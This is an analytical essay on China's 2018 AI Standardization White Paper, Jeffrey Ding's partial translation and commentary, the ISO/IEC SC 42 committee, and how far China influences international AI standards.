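# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI Standardization White Paper and China's Influence over AI Standards

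## What is China's 2018 white paper on AI standards, and what did Ding translate?

The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization is a Chinese planning document from January 2018. Drafted under government direction, it reviews the technical standards for artificial intelligence existing at the time and proposes a system of new ones. In June 2018 Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of China's technology policy, translated two of its sections into English. He also wrote a commentary on the document with Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, and wrote about standard-setting again in a 2021 assessment and a 2026 study.

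### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how to build, describe or test a product, process or system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard more loosely as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something," as quoted in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). For example, an ISO standard sets the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimeters, so a printer made in one country can use paper made in another. No law requires paper mills to make A4, but they will have trouble selling other sizes. Most standards are voluntary in the same way, unless a law or contract requires them.

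ISO shares its work on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both are national standards bodies, one for each country, which vote on proposed standards. A member first submits a new work item, and the committee votes on whether to take it up; several countries must also promise to provide experts. Those experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a fuller draft for comment, revises it, and puts a "draft international standard" to the vote. That draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. The process commonly takes about three years.

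The committee for AI standards is SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a subcommittee of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. It dates from October 2017. Its secretariat is the national body that circulates drafts, holds ballots and keeps the calendar. The chair presides over the committee and must set national interest aside under ISO's rules. Experts debate the text of standards in working groups and study groups, each led by a convener. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, report that the American National Standards Institute won SC 42's secretariat and that Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became its chair.

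The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is the government body responsible for national standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) does much of the drafting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which later translated the white paper (CESI 2018), describes CESI as a think tank subordinate to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

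Both bodies were acting on a larger plan, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). China's cabinet, the State Council, issued it in July 2017 with the aim of making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Its goals for 2020, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), include "initial AI technology standards" and an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.

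DigiChina translates Chinese documents on technology policy and publishes commentary on them. It is now based at Stanford University, but in 2018 it was a project of New America, a Washington think tank. Ding was then a doctoral student at Oxford and a researcher at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Triolo followed technology policy at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, and Sacks was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

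### Who wrote the white paper, and what is in it

The cover of the Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), lists CESI as the compiling body and a department of SAC as the guiding body. The white paper then lists 30 contributing organizations, including CESI, of which 21 are firms, five are universities and four are research institutes. The list includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance; the face-recognition companies SenseTime, CloudWalk and DeepGlint; and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The organizations are not listed in order of rank, and the white paper shows which organization wrote what only in the case studies at the back.

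The document is 98 pages long, according to Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018), published the week the document was released. Much of it is a primer on machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition, the AI industry, and the work of foreign and Chinese standards committees. At that point, SC 42's first two projects, on terminology and on a framework for machine-learning systems, had just passed their opening votes. ISO and IEC published both standards in 2022.

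At the center of the plan is a framework of five layers:

- foundations, meaning terminology, reference architecture, data and testing;
- platforms and support, such as chips, sensors and cloud computing;
- key technologies, from language processing to the recognition of faces and fingerprints;
- products and services, including robots and vehicles;
- applications in particular industries, such as medicine, finance and manufacturing.

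A sixth category, safety and ethics, cuts across all the others.

An annex lists 200 standards under the framework, of which 81 were already in force, 88 were in preparation and 31 were only proposals. The selection is broad. The "intelligent vehicles" category includes a 1996 specification for the radio systems of unmanned reconnaissance aircraft and a safety standard for industrial trucks whose title excludes driverless ones. Nearly all the published national standards have the code GB/T, which means they are recommended. Only two, on the safety of industrial robots and of those same trucks, are mandatory and have the code GB.

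Two figures in the English commentary need correcting against the Chinese text. Ding and colleagues write that the white paper marks 23 standards as urgently needed, but the table in CESI has 31 rows, the same 31 that the annex lists as proposals. The error probably arose because row 23 is the last on its page and the other eight are on the next page. Eight of the 31 standards concern voice systems and smart speakers.

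The other error matters more for judging Chinese influence. The commentary says ISO and IEC are in the process of adopting 20 of the listed standards, but those 20 are Chinese standards that adopt international ones. The relevant column of the annex gives the number of the foreign standard adopted and whether the Chinese text is identical or modified. For instance, China's 2010 standard on exchanging biometric data is a modified version of an international text from 2006. The white paper also records a 2017 Chinese proposal for an international standard on "affective computing", the machine handling of emotion, which another subcommittee of the same joint committee accepted as a project.

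### The two sections that Ding translated

Ding translated sections 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, and 3.4, on why standardization matters, which together take up about five pages of the original. DigiChina published its *Translation* (2018), which Triolo edited, on June 20, with an editor's note that it covers "some of the most interesting parts". The sections were not presented as a representative sample.

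The AI Standardization White Paper treats AI's autonomy as a safety problem. Once someone switches a system on, it keeps making decisions without further instruction, and its designers may not be able to predict the risks. The paper also argues that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear technology. A nuclear program needs heavy infrastructure that a regulator can watch, whereas anyone with the skills can build an AI product cheaply anywhere, and nobody can easily track how the program runs or spreads. The paper concludes that traditional controls won't work, so regulators have to make sure that AI meets ethical requirements, beginning with design goals that match the interests and morals of most people. It also calls for clear duties for developers, manufacturers and users, and for international rules, since the people behind one system may live in several countries.

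The premise about infrastructure is out of date for the largest models, which now take data centers costing billions of dollars to train, though copying and running a finished open model is still cheap. The premise also never strongly supported the conclusion. If a regulator cannot see who is building a system, a requirement that the builder act ethically is as hard to enforce as any other, and the drafters don't explain how anyone would check compliance.

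On ethics, readers of the commentary will find four principles. In the text itself there are two, and the second has two parts:

- **Human interests.** AI should ultimately benefit human welfare, which for the drafters includes respect for human rights. Their example of a danger is a university that trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, the algorithm can make the bias worse with each round.
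- **Liability.** Someone must answer for what a system does. In development this calls for *transparency*: people should know how and why an AI reaches a particular decision, because otherwise they cannot allocate blame. In commercial use it calls for *consistency of rights and responsibilities*. Companies must keep proper records and accept review of their algorithms, but may protect core parameters as trade secrets.

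These last two are in tension, as the drafters acknowledge. They write that companies and government have not yet fully put the consistency principle into practice, that engineers tend to ignore ethics, and that trade secrecy is out of balance with transparency. They offer no rule for deciding when secrecy should give way.

In the excerpt on privacy, the white paper says that existing rules depend on users agreeing to let a company collect certain information. AI undermines this consent because it can infer what users never disclosed, by deriving private facts from public data or by learning about someone's friends, relatives and colleagues from that one person's online behavior. The agreed scope of collection then has no clear limit. The white paper therefore calls for law and standards to govern collection and use directly, because "merely getting the consent of the data owner is not enough",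 and to regulate inferences that go beyond what people agreed to share. It also suggests an "algorithmic agent", software that would grant or refuse permissions on a person's behalf as circumstances change.

The white paper also applies this worry to the state. AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, and the possible harm from misuse by departments or individual officials "should be given sufficient attention". This is frank for a document produced under two arms of the Chinese government, but it is thin, because none of the remedies that follow mentions government agencies.

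Section 3.4 gives four reasons for writing standards. Standards help turn research into products that firms can sell at scale. They raise quality because testers can check products such as face recognition systems and service robots against a specification. They also protect users, and the section cites the "trolley problem" in automated driving and worries about fingerprint data on Apple phones. Finally, they keep markets open. Large companies tie customers to their own deep-learning frameworks and interfaces, which makes data hard to move, but common formats would let customers switch.

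### What the selection leaves out

These five pages are cautious and focus on trust and consent, but the fuller text also presents standards as a way for China to gain international influence. The preface, in CSET's translation, places China and the rest of the world "basically on the same starting line". It says China can "seize the commanding heights of standards innovation" if it moves fast, but may lose the chance if it doesn't. The final chapter, in CESI's Chinese text, calls for gathering the best of Chinese industry and research to take part in international standards and raise the country's *huayuquan* (话语权, "right to speak"), meaning its say in setting international rules.

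The CSET and DigiChina translations also differ slightly in wording. A sentence that appears in both the preface and section 3.4 calls standardization the *zhigaodian* (制高点) of industrial competition. CSET translates the term as "commanding heights", which keeps the military image of the Chinese word. DigiChina translates the phrase as "a key point in industrial competition".

The omitted parts also change how the privacy passage reads. According to the preface, AI can help humanity "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and can much improve social governance while protecting public security. Annex 2 presents ten applications as models. The first is Alibaba's "city brain", which pools data from companies, the police, government departments and telecom operators to manage traffic and detect incidents. Another identifies crowds for public security. These parts don't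 cancel what the drafters wrote about consent, but the same organizations put their names to both, and the excerpts include only the passage on consent.

Ding's selection also omits a list of obstacles that tempers the white paper's ambition. The drafters concede that the industry cannot agree on what AI is, that Chinese committees overlap, that the country needs to improve its capacity for innovation, and that ethics and safety standards tend to lag behind the technology.

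### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from attackers). Ding and colleagues note the ambiguity when they describe the framework. CSET's translators chose "safety" in the title of section 3.3 ("Safety, ethical, and privacy issues") and "security" in the title of section 5.2.6 ("Security/ethics standards").

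The choice between "security" and "safety" can change what a sentence is about. In section 3.3.1, the drafters propose to spell out the rights and obligations of developers, manufacturers and users in order to implement what the DigiChina version calls "security assurance requirements". An English reader will think of hacking and data leaks. With "safety", the sentence would be about accidents and who pays for them, which fits the surrounding discussion of fault better.

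The annex lists ten entries under *anquan*. Nine have titles that begin "information security technology" and deal with matters such as cloud services and networked sensors. The tenth, the only one on the urgent list, is about "situational awareness", a term from network defense. None is about ethics. The urgent list also includes a test of *anquan* for virtual-reality headsets, next to a test of comfort, and there the word almost certainly means safety rather than security. The white paper acknowledges that few standards yet dealt with the safety of AI itself, and it recommends work on risk, ethical design and assessment. In January 2018, the "safety and ethics" band across the framework mostly represented work that was still to be done.

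### The documents that followed inside China

In the same month as the white paper, SAC approved a national group to coordinate AI standards, with its secretariat at CESI. More documents soon followed. The first, CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), covers only *anquan*.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) carried more authority than the earlier white paper, which was advice from a think tank. Five central bodies, including SAC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the guidelines jointly. The guidelines called for China to finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards, including ethics, by 2021 and to have an initial system in place by 2023, with priority for data, algorithms, systems and services.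 They also expanded the framework from six parts to eight, with a separate heading for chips, system software and development frameworks, and added brain-inspired and quantum computing to the list of technologies.

CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) followed a year later. It put the guidelines into effect with a new list of standards and added an appendix on SC 42's output. The number of contributors almost doubled, to 57. IBM's Chinese arm remained a contributor and Microsoft's joined, while Intel and Panasonic are no longer listed.

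*Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), CSET's translation of that year's official plan, gives the rise of large models as a reason for updating the standards and divides the industry into basic, framework, model and application layers. MIIT and three other bodies set targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in drafting more than 20 international standards. CSET had not seen a 2025 edition when it published its translation.

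Most of the detailed work now goes through SAC/TC28/SC42, a national committee that mirrors SC 42 and shares its number. A mirror committee prepares a country's positions for the international body and helps turn international standards into national ones. This one first met in August 2020 with 48 members, according to the business-news site EqualOcean. CESI runs its secretariat.

The committee has grown fast. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), by a European project that follows Chinese standardization, lists 27 working groups and 602 member companies in July 2025. By then China had published 83 national AI standards and 53 for particular sectors. Comparing the 83 with the 81 listed in 2018 doesn't measure progress, because the older list included standards for smart televisions and industrial trucks.

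The 2018 white paper's list of urgent standards included one for representing and compressing neural networks, and by 2025 the committee had national standards in that area. It had also adopted SC 42's texts on AI terminology and on management systems for AI. Work on ethics and safety moved more slowly. The working group on trustworthy AI had one published national standard, on evaluating deep-learning algorithms, and SESEC lists a standard for evaluating the alignment of large language models among the group's drafts.

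## What did Ding, Triolo and Sacks conclude about China's aims?

In the commentary accompanying the translation, Ding and colleagues concluded that the Chinese government wants to write AI standards both for economic gain and for a larger say in how the world governs AI. They saw the January 2018 white paper and an international committee meeting in Beijing that April as its first steps. The Chinese documents support most of what they say about motives, but their claims about what China gained at the meeting are less well supported.

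### Standards at home and abroad

Inside China, standards work much like regulation. A law sets a general duty, a standard fills in the details, and an auditor can check a company against the standard even if it is not formally binding. Chinese authorities had issued dozens of standards for information technology in the previous two years, many of them on cybersecurity and the digital economy. One, on the security of personal information, is meant to give users more control over what companies do with their data. Ding, Triolo and Sacks add that the government did not want rules strict enough to slow AI down, and they call this tension unresolved.

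International standards offer Beijing income and the prestige of the "right to speak", but no such hold over foreign companies. The commentary's firmest prediction is therefore that the effort would, "at minimum", significantly shape AI within China.

Ding and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where many in industry wanted regulators to apply each sector's existing rules to AI. They quote Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, who held that existing law already covered AI well on privacy, security, safety and ethics. The difference is one of degree, since an Obama administration research plan had also called for AI standards, benchmarks and testbeds.

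### Why the government wants to write standards

Standards can make AI more valuable by letting systems work together. If companies record data in the same format, they can pool it, and one company's software can work with another's. In the white paper's chapter on the standards China needs, for example, CESI asks for an agreed way to represent and compress neural networks, so that users' data is not tied to one company's deep-learning framework.

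A standard can also earn money. Some standards require the use of a patented technology, so every company that builds to the standard owes the patent's owner a royalty, as happens with 5G equipment. Such a patent is called a standard-essential patent. A popular Chinese saying puts companies that make standards in the first tier, those that make technology in the second and those that make products in the third. A country may also develop standards defensively, to reduce the royalties it pays. Encode, an advocacy group, gives the example of the DVD. American, European and Japanese companies led the development of DVD standards in the 1990s, and in the mid-2000s China used its own standards development to bargain for lower royalties.

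Ding and colleagues cite a word count as evidence that standards matter to the planners. The Chinese word for "standards" appears 24 times in the AIDP, the State Council's 2017 plan, and the word for "policy" appears 26 times. The count suggests that the planners took standards seriously, but it doesn't show what they wanted from them, and a saying about companies is weak evidence of state policy. The plan's targets are better evidence, because they list initial AI standards alongside an internationally competitive industry among the goals for 2020.

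Public trust is another motive. An accident with a service robot could turn people against the technology, and agreed tests might catch the fault first. DigiChina's translated excerpts support this, stating that the public must trust that the benefits far outweigh the harms, and "only then is it possible to develop AI". Ding and colleagues also connect public trust to the AIDP's concern for social stability, including the income gap and the urban-rural divide, but this connection is weaker because testing robots does not reduce inequality.

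Finally, Chinese representatives had played little part in setting the rules of the global internet, and the government did not want to be absent again now that China had a large market and leading technology companies. Since algorithms made in China would affect users elsewhere, it also wanted a leading part in setting international rules on safety and ethics.

SESEC notes that although SAC guided the drafting of the white paper, people still saw it as a professional institute's report, usable only as a general reference. The white paper is good evidence of what standards officials and their industry partners hoped for, but the AIDP is stronger evidence of the central government's aims.

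### The Beijing meeting of April 2018

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, held its first meeting in Beijing on April 18–20, 2018. According to *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a presentation by Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, 87 delegates attended from 17 countries, of which 15 were full members and two were observers. By the end of May, SC 42 had 19 full members.

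CESI coordinated the large Chinese delegation, and CESI's vice president, Sun Wenlong, led it. Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek took part, along with Peking University, Renmin University, Beihang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The delegation presented the white paper. Chinese representatives also proposed work on representing neural networks, compressing models and "knowledge maps", which store facts as a network of linked items.

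The committee set up four groups:

| Group | Convener from | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group 1, foundational standards | Canada | Draft standards on AI terminology and on machine-learning systems |
| Study Group 1, computational approaches | China | Study the techniques that AI systems use, and industry practice |
| Study Group 2, trustworthiness | Ireland | Study transparency, bias, robustness, safety and privacy |
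| Study Group 3, use cases and applications | Japan | Collect examples of AI in use |

Ding and colleagues call all four "working groups", although they list three as study groups. The difference matters for judging influence because a working group drafts standards, whereas these study groups could only investigate, report back and propose projects. The editors of the two drafts came from Germany and the United Kingdom. China's convener, a CESI official, is named as Liu Yuli in the commentary but as Tangli Liu by ILNAS and on the committee's own page, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The page also lists the study group's secretary as being from China.

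The parent committee, JTC 1, had filled the top posts six months earlier. Ding and colleagues cite unnamed people familiar with the process who said that countries hotly contested the secretariat before it went to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The authors consider this post important because such committees often lack the staff and expertise to manage everything themselves, so the secretariat guides much of the work. They call the choice of Beijing as host and Huawei's Wael Diab as chair "a consolation of sorts" for China.

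The decision's text, which IEC (2017) circulated for ratification, only partly fits this account. A single resolution, at JTC 1's October 2017 meeting in Russia, gave the United States the secretariat and made Diab chair. Eighteen national bodies, including China's, approved it and none opposed it. The resolution also records that China had offered to host the first meeting and was interested in a vice-chair post under ISO's twinning scheme, which pairs members from developed and developing countries.

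A unanimous vote can follow hard bargaining, so the resolution doesn't disprove the contest. But Diab's appointment seems a doubtful consolation for China. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists Diab under the American national body, so on paper the United States held both top posts, and no vice-chair appears among the past or present officers. The chair counts as a gain for China only if one goes by Diab's employer rather than delegation, and the commentary mentions only the employer.

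### From seats to influence

Ding, Triolo and Sacks write that SC 42 belongs to a system that produces 85 percent of all international product standards. China hosted the committee's first meeting, led one of its groups and put forward proposals. The committee also seemed likely to take on social questions such as algorithmic bias. They argue that these facts together "could enable Chinese actors to influence a wide range of issues", including ethical and social norms.

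Each step is weaker than it looks. The 85 percent figure covers the whole system, while SC 42 was a new committee with two projects of its own and some big data projects it was taking over. Hosting gives a country visibility and perhaps a larger delegation, but no extra vote, and China was one of 19 full members.

The wide agenda also predated the Beijing meeting. JTC 1 had recommended "societal concerns" as a topic in October 2017, in a resolution that IEC circulated. ISO's Technical Management Board then excluded it, and in Beijing the committee asked the board to lift the exclusion. ILNAS reports that the committee gave bias, human safety and eavesdropping by AI as examples of what it wanted to consider. Most of these questions belonged with the trustworthiness group, which had an Irish convener. In October 2018, the committee assigned societal concerns to the groups on trustworthiness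 and use cases, neither of which had a Chinese convener. China's one post had little to do with the issues on which Ding, Triolo and Sacks feared its influence.

Influence is still possible, since a convener can steer a discussion and a study group's report can become the basis of a standard. Ding, Triolo and Sacks are therefore fair to say "could", but they are less careful elsewhere. They call the meeting a "major win" for China's standards bodies and expect those bodies to "play a leading role" in writing international AI standards from then on. One study group out of four is evidence of a role, but hardly a leading one. They also concede near the end that technological breakthroughs and companies' market shares will drive standards in most cases. If so, committee seats matter less than the rest of the commentary implies.

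Their one measure of results is also modest. They thought ISO and IEC were adopting 20 of the listed standards, a tenth of the list. Of these, 19 were in biometrics, an established field, one was in robotics, and none was about ethics. The 20 are in fact Chinese versions of international standards, so the figure shows that China was following international work. It is weak evidence of what Chinese experts might achieve later in a new committee.

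Ding and colleagues also predicted that China would contribute mainly to standards for products and applications, because companies such as Alibaba and Baidu had experience using AI to solve business problems. The proposals they report from Beijing, on neural networks and knowledge maps, don't fit this prediction well, because those topics belong to the "key technologies" layer of the white paper's framework, a level below products and applications.

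### Civil society and lock-in

Ding, Triolo and Sacks's main political worry is who takes part in setting standards. If Chinese officials and experts succeed in shaping the standards, policy "may skew" toward government-driven technical organizations and weaken the independent groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe. They note that no major civil society group of that kind helped to draft the white paper, and give the Partnership on AI, the AI Now Institute and a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning as examples.

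Independent groups were absent, but China explains only part of the problem. The participants ILNAS lists for the Beijing meeting were companies, research organizations and national standards bodies, and independent groups have a weak position in that setting whichever country is influential. The committee did give outside groups a limited role. At the same meeting, it agreed to approach the Partnership on AI about becoming a liaison, a status that lets an outside organization contribute but not vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records that this liaison was established in October 2019, some months after one with Consumers International.

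Ding, Triolo and Sacks also warn that China's "assertive approach" risks technological lock-in and less competition. They don't explain how, but lock-in usually happens because changing a standard is expensive once many companies have built products to it, even if a better technique comes along. The risk is greatest when a committee sets a standard while the technology is still changing quickly, as AI was in 2018.

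The white paper, by contrast, used lock-in as an argument for standards. Both arguments can be right, because a common format frees customers from one supplier but ties everyone to the format and, if the format depends on a patented method, to the patent's owner.

### "Dominance" or "initiative"

In their commentary, Ding and colleagues write that the white paper describes standardization as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance" and to keeping Chinese products competitive. The quoted phrase makes China's aims sound more aggressive than its source does, because a reader will assume that China is seizing the dominance.

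In Ding's own translation, published the same day, the sentence describes other countries' plans. It presents the United States, the European Union and Japan as "trying to seize a new round of science and technology initiative". The Chinese text in CESI, *力图抢占新一轮科技主导权*, has the same subject.

The disputed word is *zhudaoquan* (主导权), literally the power to lead or direct. The commentary's "dominance" is closer to it than the translation's "initiative", which is vaguer because in English it can also mean a government program. "Leadership" would work as well and sound less threatening. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* also uses "dominance" for the word in the preface, where the subject is again "the world's developed nations". The commentary, unlike the translation, therefore has the wrong subject.

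The commentary has some support, since the preface's reference to "commanding heights" shows that the drafters wanted China to compete with these countries. But leading in writing standards is a narrower ambition than dominating technology. Two paragraphs after the disputed sentence, the drafters concede that China still lags behind developed countries overall, with relatively large gaps in core algorithms and high-end chips.

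The stronger wording reached a wider public a year later, in July 2019, when Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* said that China sees influence over the world's AI standards as essential to "seizing a new round of technology dominance". The article attributes the quotation to "the Chinese report" and credits Ding with translating the report into English. But the corresponding passage in the published translation does not use the word "dominance", and China is not its subject.

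Axios also writes that the Chinese delegation won "plum spots on planning groups" in Beijing, but the recorded positions are a convener and a secretary on a single study group. Axios keeps the word "could" when it quotes Ding and colleagues on Chinese influence over ethical norms. However, it attributes that possible influence to "China's strong showing" alone, while Ding and colleagues wrote that it also depended on the committee's wide scope.

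## How much influence does China have over digital and AI standards?

Ding addressed this question in *China's Growing Influence over the Rules of the Digital Road*, an April 2021 essay for the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence*, by de La Bruyère, Kania and colleagues. Three years earlier, Ding, Triolo and Sacks had treated committee seats and proposals as signs of future influence. In the 2021 essay, Ding examined how reliable such signs are and concluded that China's influence had undoubtedly grown but that the usual figures exaggerate it.

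### The evidence of growth

Ding cites five measures:

- Chinese submissions to ISO and IEC had grown by 20 percent a year in recent years, a figure from Ding's own ChinAI newsletter.
- In 2019 Chinese organizations sent 830 documents on wired communications to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards. South Korea, the United States and Japan together sent fewer, according to the *Financial Times* in August 2020.
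- The number of ISO and IEC committee secretariats that China held had risen by about 70 percent in a decade, according to the US-China Business Council in February 2020.
- Huawei held the third-highest number of standard-essential patents for 5G, after Samsung and Qualcomm, according to the Cyber Creative Institute, a Japanese research firm, in October 2020.
- The IEC elected its first Chinese president, Shu Yinbiao, in October 2018.

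Only the patent figure comes close to measuring influence on a finished standard. The number of submissions shows how much effort China puts in, and the number of secretariats shows how many positions it holds. The IEC's president has a prominent post, but the committees draft the standards. The ITU figure is also a poor guide to 5G, because it counts documents on wired communications, whereas mobile standards come mainly from an industry partnership called 3GPP, as the Dutch research institute Clingendael points out.

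The number of Chinese secretariats at ISO had already stopped growing when Ding wrote. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, count 69 in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016. China ranked sixth, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan.

Ding had no comparable numbers for AI. The evidence of a trend there consists of Chinese plans, including the white paper, which show China's ambition but not how much influence it has.

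### Why the counts exaggerate

More Chinese nationals in senior posts do not necessarily give China power over the agenda. Ding found no systematic evidence that working groups with Chinese leaders are more receptive to proposals from Chinese firms. Some of these leaders try to keep politics out of the work, while others show favoritism.

Submission counts are even less reliable. Committees reject a high proportion of Chinese proposals for poor quality before the later stages of drafting. Many provinces and cities reward companies for the number of proposals they submit, and some participants split one proposal into several to raise the national total. Ding sees the same problem in counts of Chinese patents and publications.

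Suppose a company sends a committee 10 proposals in a year, and 2 of them become standards. The next year its city starts paying for each submission, so the company splits the same 10 proposals into 50. The committee recombines the pieces of the two good ones and again publishes 2 standards. Submissions have risen fivefold, but the committee now publishes one standard per 25 submissions instead of one per 5, and the company has as much influence as before. Without splitting, submissions growing 20 percent a year would take about nine years to rise fivefold. Ding doesn't estimate how much of the actual growth in submissions came from splitting, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether influence rose.

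China's role also looks smaller when compared with that of other countries. China had risen a great deal in the number of chairs and vice-chairs it held on ISO and IEC technical committees, but it was still below the United States and Germany. For AI in particular, Ding cites a 2020 Peking University master's thesis by Francis Devlin, who found "moderate levels" of Chinese representation in the ISO and IEC groups on AI and "exaggerated perceptions" of Chinese influence among the US, EU and Australian governments. A single thesis is weak evidence, but it dealt specifically with the AI groups, and SC 42's later figures agree with it.

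Chinese firms do not always vote together. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, voted for a 5G standard led by the American chip company Qualcomm when an alternative from Huawei was available. Ding adds that research from 2004 found Chinese firms backing foreign technology leaders over standards the state favored. But the Lenovo case also shows that firms face pressure to conform. When the vote came to light in May 2018, the news site TechNode reported a public backlash against it as "unpatriotic". Sheehan and Feldgoise recount a 2021 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. Lenovo's vote is therefore good evidence that Chinese interests can diverge, but weaker evidence that firms remain free to act on those interests.

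### The case for greater concern

Emily de La Bruyère, a consultant who wrote the roundtable's opening essay, starts from the goal Xi Jinping announced in February 2014 of making China a "network great power" (*wangluo qiangguo*). She interprets this as a plan to define the systems on which the digital economy will run, such as 5G, electronic payments and logistics platforms, much as the United States shaped the world order after 1945. International standards bodies are only one means of doing this. Another is the Digital Silk Road, China's program of building digital infrastructure abroad. China's advantage would come from "asymmetric integration", which means making itself indispensable to the global system while keeping its own market relatively protected.

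If de La Bruyère is right, counts of committee posts miss much of China's influence. However, the evidence comes mostly from Xi's statements and from Chinese officials and academics interpreting them. It shows China's ambition, which Ding doesn't dispute, far better than it shows China's success.

In DigiChina's specialist forum *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021), Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations says China could spread values through standards, because people normally take a standard for granted once it is in use. He thinks only a tiny share of Chinese standards reflect authoritarian values, however. The usual example is "New IP", a redesign of internet protocols that Huawei and others proposed at the ITU. Patrick Lozada of the Telecommunications Industry Association says in the same forum that it pushes the internet's architecture toward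 state control. Rühlig also warns that complex standards are hard to review fully, so a country could get one adopted with a weakness that it later exploits.

Rühlig still worries about lock-in through infrastructure deals. A country that buys a railway or network built to Chinese standards may depend on Chinese suppliers for parts and repairs, and this dependence can become political. Ding also takes the risk seriously, noting that Chinese investment sometimes comes on the condition that the recipient accept Chinese industrial standards.

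Researchers disagree about the extent of this lock-in. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond a handful of railways, and quote Chinese standards experts who say that the many mutual recognition agreements have "no substance". Clingendael takes the agreements more seriously. By September 2019 China had signed 90 of them with 52 countries and regions, and the institute expects partners that adopt Chinese norms to support those norms later in international bodies. That is plausible, but a country can sign an agreement without building to Chinese standards or voting for them.

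### Why AI may differ from 5G

Helen Toner, then at CSET, argues in DigiChina's forum that people generalize too readily from 5G. Phones and networks have to work together almost everywhere, so a company can hardly opt out of the common standard. Earlier generations of mobile technology had already established where and how the standards would be written. The parts of 5G also had to be delivered as one package, and Chinese companies entered the discussions with a clear technological lead.

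AI lacks these features, according to Toner. It is a collection of different techniques and uses, and nothing dictates which organization's standards, if any, companies will adopt. Different bodies will probably standardize different parts of it, so interfering with any one standards process would achieve little. Toner expects most state-driven Chinese involvement to lower the quality of standards rather than give China a geopolitical advantage.

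Toner used USB-C as an example of a standard that companies could ignore, because the iPhone still used Apple's own cable. Apple switched to USB-C in 2023, after the European Union passed a law requiring a common charging port. A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once a large market writes it into law, and this could happen with AI standards too.

Sheehan and Feldgoise, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Washington misunderstands how standards bodies work. Anyone who wants to impose a bad standard has to get it past experts who decide largely by consensus, and then persuade companies to use it. Most companies will ignore a standard that doesn't suit them. Sheehan and Feldgoise also examined 15 submissions from US private-sector organizations to a government inquiry, published in December 2021. Only one respondent described an instance of undue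 Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise caution that respondents may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington.

They make an exception for the ITU's standards arm, where members are states and the checks are weaker. China can take a domestic standard through that body and then require it at home as an "international" one, which helps it get around trade rules against using national standards to shut out foreign firms. This influence protects the Chinese market even if no foreign company uses the standard.

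These arguments suggest that Chinese influence is most worrying where companies must use a common standard or where buyers cannot easily change supplier. Telecommunications and railways fit that description much better than most of AI did in 2021.

### China's position in ISO and SC 42

Ding's 2021 judgment that China was "far from being the leader" still holds fairly well for committee leadership, but no longer for participation. As of March 2025, China took part in 778 ISO committees, the most of any country in Clingendael's table, followed by Germany with 721. It held 90 secretariats, compared with 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States, which puts it third, although Clingendael's text calls it second. China runs about one in nine of the committees it belongs to, compared with about one in six for the United States and one in five for Germany.

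China's position in SC 42 has barely changed since the first meeting in 2018. The American national body still holds the secretariat, and Wael Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The China-led study group on computational approaches became Working Group 5 in 2019, and a Chinese convener has led it since, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's records. The group on use cases once had a Chinese secretary, but Japan now holds that post.

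The table below combines figures from CESI's July presentation, *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), with the September list of officers in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards led, of 81 published or in development | 9 | 8 | 31 |
| Registered experts | over 100 | over 400 | over 300 |
| Conveners of the five working groups | 1 | 1 | 2 |
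| SC 42's conveners of the six joint groups | 0 | 0 | 3 |

SC 42's own total in September was higher, at 40 published standards and 61 active projects, so the shares are approximate. The European Union also has an advantage in such a table because each member has its own national body and vote. "Moderate" still seems the right word for China's role. China leads about a ninth of the projects, as many as the United States with far fewer experts, but Europe leads more than three times as many.

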